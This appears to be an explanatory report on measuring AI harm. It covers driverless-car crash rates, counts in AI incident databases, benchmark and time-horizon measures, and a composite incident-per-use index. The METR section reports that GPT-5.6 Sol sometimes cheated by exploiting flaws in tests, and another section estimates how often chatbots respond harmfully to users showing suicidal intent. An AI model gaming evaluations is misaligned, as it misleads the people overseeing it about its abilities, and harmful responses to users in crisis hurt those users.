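Both analyses count every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged the driverless car to be the main contributor in five of the 64 Waymo crashes, and possibly in another five. Counting only those would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, because the human rate includes crashes the driver didn't cause. Judging fault would also mean relying heavily on the operator's description of the crash. Jang found a sign that this may be a problem when he used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' descriptions. Contact data showed the driverless car striking the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

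Including every crash also helps test the suspicion that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other people to hit them. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did. These results don't suggest that Waymo's cars avoid hitting others by getting hit more often.

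Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury comparison. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure somebody. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is also 82 percent. The airbag figure is strong evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the advantage.

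Towing is a poor measure of severity for a similar reason. Companies tow driverless cars that can no longer drive themselves, even when the damage is light. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

### Faults shared by a whole fleet

In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month and never returned to the market. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that a public backlash against a crash could stop the whole industry, but Waymo kept growing while Cruise closed.

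In a crash rate, this collision would count as a single pedestrian injury. It was alarming partly because the car's software could respond so badly after an impact, and other cars in the fleet ran on similar software. A software fault can affect thousands of cars on the same day, whereas a human driver's mistake usually affects only one. The uncertainty intervals for Waymo's crash rates are calculated as if crashes happen independently, so they do not account for this kind of fault.

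The relevant exposure for such a fault may be the number of software updates. If a company has released 60 updates without a serious fleet-wide failure, the same rule of 3/n gives a 95 percent upper limit of 5 percent on the chance of failure per update, however many miles the cars have driven. Testing and gradual releases can provide further evidence of safety, but a low crash rate alone cannot rule out a rare failure across the fleet.

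Many cars could also stop at once, for example after losing their data connection. Waymo responds to concerns about stopped cars by noting that it counts any collision with one. But the crash rate doesn't include cases where a stopped car blocks an ambulance without a collision. Measuring that harm would require a separate count, such as hours of blocked road per million miles.

### What a mile is worth

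Miles traveled with a passenger are a reasonable measure of a taxi's benefit, because people take taxis to cover distance. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. That is still 64 percent below the benchmark of 3.77 for human driving. The comparison is also harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers travel without passengers too.

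Total harm depends on whether driverless taxis replace other driving. Waymo argues that it would need to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before crashes rose overall. At 18 percent of the human injury crash rate, the service reduces injury crashes if more than 18 of every 100 miles its cars drive replace human driving. If its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, Waymo could increase the number of people hurt on the road even with a much lower crash rate than human drivers.

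Chatbots and software agents have no unit of use as good as the mile. Miles on similar streets carry broadly similar risks, but one chatbot message may ask for a recipe and the next for a drug dose. A bad answer may cause harm days later, with no police report to connect the two, and nobody has measured how often people give each other equally bad advice. When Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, they had no record of how many people used the tools, so they estimated exposure from GitHub stars, which are bookmarks for software projects. People can star a project without ever using it, or make thousands of deepfakes without starring anything.

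## What can counts of AI incidents tell us?

Most AI systems have no equivalent of a crash report or a mileage record, so people who want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous often count the incidents that reach the news. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "citizen reporting" because journalists, watchdogs and members of the public supply the reports. When CSET surveyed AI incident collections, it found only two organisations gathering reports this way.

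### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that began in 2020. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it was inspired by a public list of software security flaws and is meant to stop similar incidents from happening again. It doesn't need to be a representative sample for that purpose.

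Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post, and editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the editors had recorded 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so the count depends partly on how much time those people have.

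Under the AI Incident Database's guide, editors count an event once, even if later articles or lawsuits cover it. If a face-recognition camera misidentifies hundreds of travellers, they can record similar cases as "variants" of one incident. They use "issue" for a harm that might happen but hasn't. The database has no fixed definition of AI, and its set of rules grows over time, so an event that editors rejected one year might qualify in another.

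The OECD's monitor identifies AI incidents automatically from news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may count a death and the lawsuit that follows months later as two incidents. By mid-2026 it contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, which could have caused a jump or drop in the series around that date.

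The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's incidents by cause and type of harm. It doesn't collect its own incidents, so it has the same gaps. Severity ratings can add new problems. Abraham and colleagues found that one set of ratings put none of 75 self-driving incidents in the "severe" category, although the incidents included fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The ratings seem to have measured the impact on national security rather than injuries.

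Incident counts depend heavily on the counting rules. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matches rose from 2 to 12, but only six of the 12 were about individual people, and the rest were safety tests and articles about large groups of users.

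### The yearly counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics, uses the AI Incident Database as its main source. The 2023 figure comes from the previous year's edition, as reported in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026).

| Year | Incidents in the AI Incident Database | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | – |
| 2024 | 233 | up 56% |
| 2025 | 362 | up 55% |

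The yearly count in the AI Incident Database stayed below 100 until 2022. Editors keep adding incidents from past years, so these totals will change. The database grew from about 1,200 incidents in October 2025 to 1,460 by mid-2026, but some of the additions may be older events. The OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025.

Williams and Scurrell treat the rise as an acceleration of documented harm and a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. Results from a survey of businesses in the same Stanford report are more mixed. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent of organisations reported an AI incident, but the share of those organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. The survey doesn't depend on journalists, but it covers only incidents that companies noticed and were willing to admit.

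The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incidents into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Using shares adjusts for growth in the total number of reports, but shares can also mislead. If a theme goes from 20 of 100 reports to 30 of 300, its share falls from 20% to 10% even though the number of reports about it rises by half.

### Why a count is not a risk

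The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in a year, it causes 20 harms per million uses, and journalists report a tenth of them. The next year, the developer halves the harm per use. Reports can still double, in at least two ways:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
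|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, much more use | 40 million | 10 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year, more coverage | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Total harm doubles in one case and stays the same in the other. Someone who had only the reports couldn't tell which case had occurred, or whether the system had instead become twice as dangerous.

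The share of harms reported can change quickly because a report has to pass several stages. Mengesha and colleagues list six: detecting the harm, attributing it to AI, recording it, disclosing it, picking up the report for the database, and judging it to be within scope. If 70 percent of cases pass each stage, about 12 percent reach the database. Raising the rate to 80 percent at every stage brings that to about 26 percent, which more than doubles the count.

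Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can be in the news within hours. But a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be reported, even if it harms far more people.

### Correcting the counts

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct incident counts with methods that public-health agencies use to track disease. They proposed three adjustments:

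1. **Delay.** They compared the dates of past incidents with the dates of the reports to estimate how many recent incidents are still missing. If half of a month's incidents have usually appeared by now, four recorded incidents become eight.
2. **Exposure.** They divided the count by a measure of use, such as miles driven.
3. **Media attention.** They estimated how many more incidents people report when Google searches for the subject rise, and removed that effect.

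They then assigned each month to one of six phases, based on how high the adjusted figure was and whether it had been rising:

- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has reported an incident.
- Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
- Rapid expansion: incidents are growing faster than use.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate is steady and high.
- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
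- Rare and mitigated: incidents are uncommon and controls seem to work.

The phases are meant to guide policy. A regulator might only monitor a rare harm, but order audits for one that is expanding rapidly.

### The test on self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues checked their method against California's mandatory collision reports. They worked out the phases for the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, then did the same for the state's reports.

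| Comparison of the two monthly series | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199 |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3% |
| Months expected to match by chance | 9.7% |
| Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) | 0.062 |

A correlation of 0.123 means the media-based counts explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in collision reports. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7).

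The method had little chance of doing well with so few incidents. The comparison covered 85 months, according to the paper, although the dates it gives span only 74. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so at most 39 months could have matched, and 13 did. The database also included incidents with human-supervised Teslas and a few incidents outside California, so the two series did not count exactly the same thing. The test is good evidence that this database can't track crashes from month to month, but it doesn't show whether media bias or a lack of data is the reason.

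A clearer example of media bias came in October 2023, when Cruise stopped its driverless operations. Its collision reports fell to nearly zero, but the media-based measure rose slightly over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in coverage. They had not adjusted the car data for media coverage because they thought such spikes were too short to matter.

They also divided the incidents by California's autonomous mileage from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles and fell by about 0.023 a month. Over four years that adds up to about 1.1 incidents per million miles, which is a large decline if it is real, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no trend, a slope at least this steep would turn up about 27 percent of the time. The paper's suggestion that growing use, not growing risk, explains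 the number of incidents is plausible but unproven. One passage in its appendix reports a steep and highly significant decline for self-driving cars, but the paper's regression results contradict it.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To illustrate this, they used the incident reports to identify the main changes in risk: Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This is a useful history of deployment but a weak test of expert judgement, because the researchers already knew what had happened. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. That assumption already presupposes an answer to whether harm per mile has changed.

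### Deepfakes without a check

There is no mandatory record of deepfake incidents to compare incident counts with. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by the GitHub stars of eight deepfake tools, counting each star half as much after two years, and adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.121).

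They then looked for a lasting change in the part of the count that the adjustments didn't explain, and found one in March 2022. The database had 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before that date and 6.5 a month over the next 43 months. The paper links the change to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Roop seems to have come out in 2023, which would be too late to explain it.

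Abraham and colleagues still found a quiet period followed by a busier one when they changed the settings, but the date of the shift ranged from September 2021 to January 2023. The phases were less stable. Abraham and colleagues call deepfakes "endemic and unmitigated", but their six-phase rules classify the same data as "endemic and mitigated". A more detailed version puts February to September 2025 in the "rare and mitigated" phase, even though those months had the highest rate of incidents on record, at 13.2 a month. This happened because the tools had gained so many stars that the adjusted figure fell.

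A stable result makes it unlikely that the rise in recorded deepfake incidents depends on one arbitrary setting. But the main findings for self-driving cars were also stable when the researchers changed the thresholds, and those phases hardly matched the collision record. Changing the settings can't reveal an error that every setting shares, such as stars being a poor measure of use. The model also includes a smooth trend over time, so its output shows whether incidents were above or below that trend, not whether each use had become more harmful.

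The same problem affects the paper's evidence on policy. The paper attributes a significant fall in deepfake risk to a TikTok rule change in August 2020, based on a comparison of the three months before the change with the three months after. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, three months contain less than one incident on average, so the result probably depends on one or two incidents.

News coverage and incident counts can also increase each other. In 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database blog described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a claim about "industrial scale" fraud to a study. The database, which relies on news reports, had become the source of a news story that could prompt more reports.

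### A simpler classification

Mengesha and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the phases paper, propose a less ambitious method. An analyst first writes a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using official records if they exist, a combination of partial sources if they don't, and expert estimates as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to answer. Otherwise, the two trends give one of four labels:

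| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is the chatbot question from the database search. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users and estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that its models gave undesired responses 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that. With these rates, they estimated about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

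Total harm rose by two thirds while harm per conversation fell by 44 percent, which makes the trend "mitigating". The model gave that label a probability of only 59 percent, with 32 percent for "unclassifiable" and 10 percent for "escalating".

Matches in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold. By these estimates, exposure tripled and harm per conversation fell to 0.56 times its earlier level, so the share of harms reported must have risen about 3.6-fold (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). This is a rough illustration, because there were only two matches in 2024 and many of the reports involved deaths or injuries, while the estimates count bad responses.

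The estimated improvement depends heavily on OpenAI's results on its own test of difficult conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues assume also describe its competitors. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of users and leaves only that share. The test probably overstates how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversations, but the trend could still be right if the test stayed the same.

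A bias that stays constant cancels out when we compare two periods. If journalists report 5 percent of harms in both years, the reports grow at the same rate as the harms. The chatbot example suggests that this comparison can be badly wrong when a subject becomes newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues also found that deepfake scams and cyberattacks were unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. That seems safer than labelling deepfake scams "endemic".

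### Mandatory reporting

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report theirs to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

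California's SB 53 requires only a handful of frontier developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026.

Wider reporting duties would mainly increase the share of harms that are reported. California received 793 collision reports from self-driving companies, about ten times the number of incidents that the AI Incident Database collected over a longer period. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines of 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents and 15 days for the mildest, along with legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. A new duty would also raise the count sharply in its first year, even if nothing had become more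 dangerous, so analysts would need to start a new data series.

Incident reports alone would not be enough to calculate an incident rate, because AI companies rarely publish how many conversations or automated decisions of each kind their systems handle. A regulator could receive a report of every serious chatbot incident in a year and still not know whether the average conversation had become safer.

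## What can stand for the benefit or progress of AI?

Analysts can divide AI harm by one of four main measures: how much people use AI, its economic value to them, how capable the best systems are, and how long a task those systems can complete. Usage is the closest equivalent to exposure, so dividing by it gives a rough risk rate. Dividing by economic value gives a risk-benefit ratio. Capability and task length measure progress, which may not benefit anyone.

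### Users, messages, tokens and spending

Companies usually report weekly users, meaning people who use a service at least once a week. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT's own records to count about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. These users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

A count of users gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe a week and someone who works with AI all day. Also, once nearly every adult uses AI, the number of users stops growing but the amount of use may keep growing, so harm per user could rise even if each use were as safe as before.

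Counting messages helps with this, but a single message can now start hours of work by an AI agent, which carries out many steps on its own. At OpenAI, agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

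Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, so token counts include long agent runs. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. Some of the growth comes from reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer. Providers count those steps even though the user may never see them.

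Spending has a different problem, because the price of a token has fallen quickly. Suppose a chatbot company switches to a reasoning model while its prices drop:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1 million | 2 million | 2 times |
| Tokens per question | 300 | 3,000 | 10 times |
| Total tokens | 300 million | 6 billion | 20 times |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $0.40 | down 96% |
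| Spending | $3,000 | $2,400 | down 20% |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 20 | 2 times |

Harm per question has not changed, but harm per token has fallen by 90 percent and harm per dollar has risen to 2.5 times what it was. An analyst could reduce both distortions by counting only the tokens in final answers and valuing them at fixed prices.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the company's internal agent use at the list prices outside developers pay. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026, up 62 percent from September, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. It seems unlikely that the amount of research done also rose 62 percent. Spending also leaves out people who use AI for free, about three quarters of AI users in an American survey in March 2026.

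### What users would accept to give it up

That survey was designed to measure consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,908 users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a payment. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve. The median value is the payment at which half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

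The mean was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115 million American users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Stanford HAI uses this figure in its AI Index and reports growth of 54 percent from $112 billion. The paper starts from $116 billion, which makes the growth 48 percent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has a newer estimate of $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent above July 2025. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so all the growth in those months came from new users.

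The total depends heavily on the roughly 12 percent of respondents who refused even $500. Counting each of their valuations as exactly $500 contributes about $60 of the $124.50 mean. The median was only $11.48. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published figure, but it would have roughly quadrupled since July 2025, when the median was $3.39. The choice between mean and median therefore changes both the size of the estimated benefit and how fast it seems to grow.

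The answers are also hypothetical, since the people surveyed were not going to lose their chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect any such bias to be similar in each survey, which would make the trend more reliable than the level. They leave out companies' profits and effects on other people, and they acknowledge that "digital addiction" could be one of those effects. An addicted user might demand a high price to stop, as a smoker might. Users who have had bad advice from a chatbot may also value it less. The surplus would then already reflect some of the harm, and dividing harm by the surplus would count that part twice.

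### What workers and companies produce

Productivity studies measure output, but their results depend on which output is counted. AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) that MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* If software failures doubled over the same period, failures per unit of coding activity would fall by 29 percent, while failures per release would rise by 54 percent. Releases are the better denominator for harm to users, because users run only released code.

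Company profits have changed even less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The benefits may still have grown, because a company whose gain rose from 1 percent of profit to 10 percent wouldn't change that share, and competition may have passed some of the gains on to customers.

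Workers' own estimates are much higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. Staff with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both figures could be right, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments and computers. But a ratio would look far better if it measured benefit by the first figure rather than the second.

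### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because the best models come to get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method.

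Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope controls how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On the steeper one, ARC-AGI, a model's expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent as its capability goes from 140 to 150. On WeirdML it rises only from 39 to 59 percent.

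A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is. That lets Epoch compare an early model with a recent one even if they have no useful test in common.

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling every difference and halving every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

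This makes "incidents per point" meaningless. Suppose incidents rise from 300 to 330 while the best model's score rises from 150 to 164. Incidents per point then rise slightly, from 2.00 to 2.01. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50, the scores would be 50 and 64, and incidents per point would fall from 6.0 to 5.2.

The growth in incidents per point of capability gained does not depend on where the capability scale sets its zero. A September 2026 data insight from Epoch puts the recent rise in capability at 14 points a year. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55 percent in 2025, or about 3 percent per point. But the same calculation could be done for almost anything that grew that year, so the figure is not evidence that the two are connected. The timing of changes is more informative. If capability starts rising faster and the incident rate does too a few months later,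 that is at least weak evidence of a connection.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though it may not extend to work that is hard to check automatically. *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether such findings mean much, because benchmarks may show only which model is better, not by how much. If so, a different but equally valid scale could turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. This is a strong objection to comparing growth rates over long periods. It is a weaker objection to findings of a sudden break in the trend, because a smooth change of scale can move a break up or down but cannot create one.

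A single score also hides uneven skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can therefore rank people and models correctly on both.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in hours, which are easier to interpret. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has a predicted 50 percent chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

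The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

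*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time is now closer to four months. But by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated.

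Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Many of the human completion times for the longest tasks are guesses, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so one more success or failure would change the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

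The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to interpret because the model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. METR (2026) got a horizon of 11.3 hours by counting these attempts as failures, 71 hours by discarding them, and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes. It considered none of the three robust. A ratio with this horizon as its denominator could change 24-fold because of the scoring rule alone.

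The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even so, equal multiples may not be equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

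METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly three hours or less on that work. Part of the gap between this estimate and METR's arises because METR's human times describe people new to a project, not experienced staff. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is growing.

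METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models scored between $0 and $3,300 on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Unlike the ECI, the measure has a natural zero, but so far it covers only one contest.

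### How much the choice matters

Suppose recorded incidents rise by 55 percent in a year, as they did in the AI Incident Database in 2025. The table divides that rise by the growth in each denominator from about mid-2025 to mid-2026.

| Denominator | Growth in a year | Incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting any effect on profit | none | up 55% |
| US users of generative AI | at least 24% | up 25% at most |
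| Large companies expanding their use of agents | 48% | up 5% |
| US consumer surplus | 58% | down 2% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points | no meaningful value |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 8 times | down 81% |

The growth in users is inferred from the surplus, which rose by 58 percent while the average value per user rose by no more than 27 percent. The growth figure for the time horizon is based on an assumed doubling every four months, because METR's measurements are too uncertain to give one for the year. With the older seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold and the ratio would fall by 53 percent.

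The ECI and the time horizon measure much the same progress on very different scales. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, the year's 14-point rise in the ECI, from 150 to 164, corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in the horizon. It would be wrong to call the same rise a 9 percent improvement, because the ECI has no true zero.

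Usage is the best denominator for judging whether AI is getting safer to use, and consumer surplus is better for judging whether the gains are keeping up with the harms. Either way, the incidents should come from the same country as the users. Time horizon is a poor denominator because a longer horizon isn't necessarily a benefit. An agent that can work for two days without supervision may be more useful than one that can work for an hour, but it can also do more damage before anyone notices. And if the horizon doubles every four months, incidents would have to grow more than eightfold in a year for the ratio to rise.

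## How is an index of AI incidents per unit of use built and tested?

The rate of road deaths per vehicle mile divides a count of deaths by an estimate of the miles driven on the same roads. AI has no such pair of records, so Trout and colleagues averaged several incomplete measures of incidents into one index, averaged several measures of use into another, and divided the first by the second. They wanted to know whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) became more reliable per unit of use between 2023 and 2025.

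The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance company, led the work. It has a commercial interest both in showing that AI is insurable and in persuading businesses that they need insurance, so it isn't obvious which result would suit it best. The published description is detailed enough for outsiders to check much of the arithmetic.

### The nine series

| Index | Series | What it counts | Missing for 2023 |
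|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database | Reported incidents involving generative or frontier AI | – |
| Incidents | OpenAI disclosures | Average of notices received, moderation actions and child-protection reports | Notices and moderation actions |
| Incidents | Anthropic disclosures | Average of banned accounts and child-protection reports | Banned accounts |
| Incidents | Lawsuits | Suits filed over generative or frontier AI | – |
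| Usage | Gemini users | People using Google's chatbot each month | – |
| Usage | ChatGPT users | People using ChatGPT each week | – |
| Usage | ChatGPT messages | Messages sent each day | Everything |
| Usage | Tokens | Tokens processed across AI providers | – |
| Usage | Business spending | Yearly spending on access to frontier models | – |

OpenAI's notices and moderation actions come from its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The child-protection reports are pieces of content each company sent to a US centre for missing and exploited children.

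Several series needed cleaning first. Trout and colleagues started with 415 entries in a database of AI lawsuits, removed four duplicates, and used keywords to select 217 that involved the right technology. 173 of those dated from 2023 to 2025. They also excluded a bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links in 2024, which followed a policy change and made up more than 80 percent of OpenAI's own moderation actions that year. Including it would have made moderation look unusually heavy in 2024 and hidden much of its growth in 2025.

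Trout and colleagues say they divided each series by its own 2023 value, so that it starts at 1, and then averaged the results, counting business spending twice to balance the four series that mostly measure consumers. If every series had a 2023 value, the usage index would be (G + C + M + T + 2S) ÷ 6, where G, C, M, T and S are the scaled series for Gemini users, ChatGPT users, messages, tokens and business spending.

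The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls all such weights value judgements. This includes equal weights, which can hide the lack of any basis for choosing. The handbook also warns about double counting. ChatGPT's numbers of users and messages tend to grow together, so including both in the usage index counts one popular product twice. An analyst could halve both weights, but that would be right only if the two series measure the same thing. If each user starts sending more messages, the number of messages adds information that the number of users lacks.

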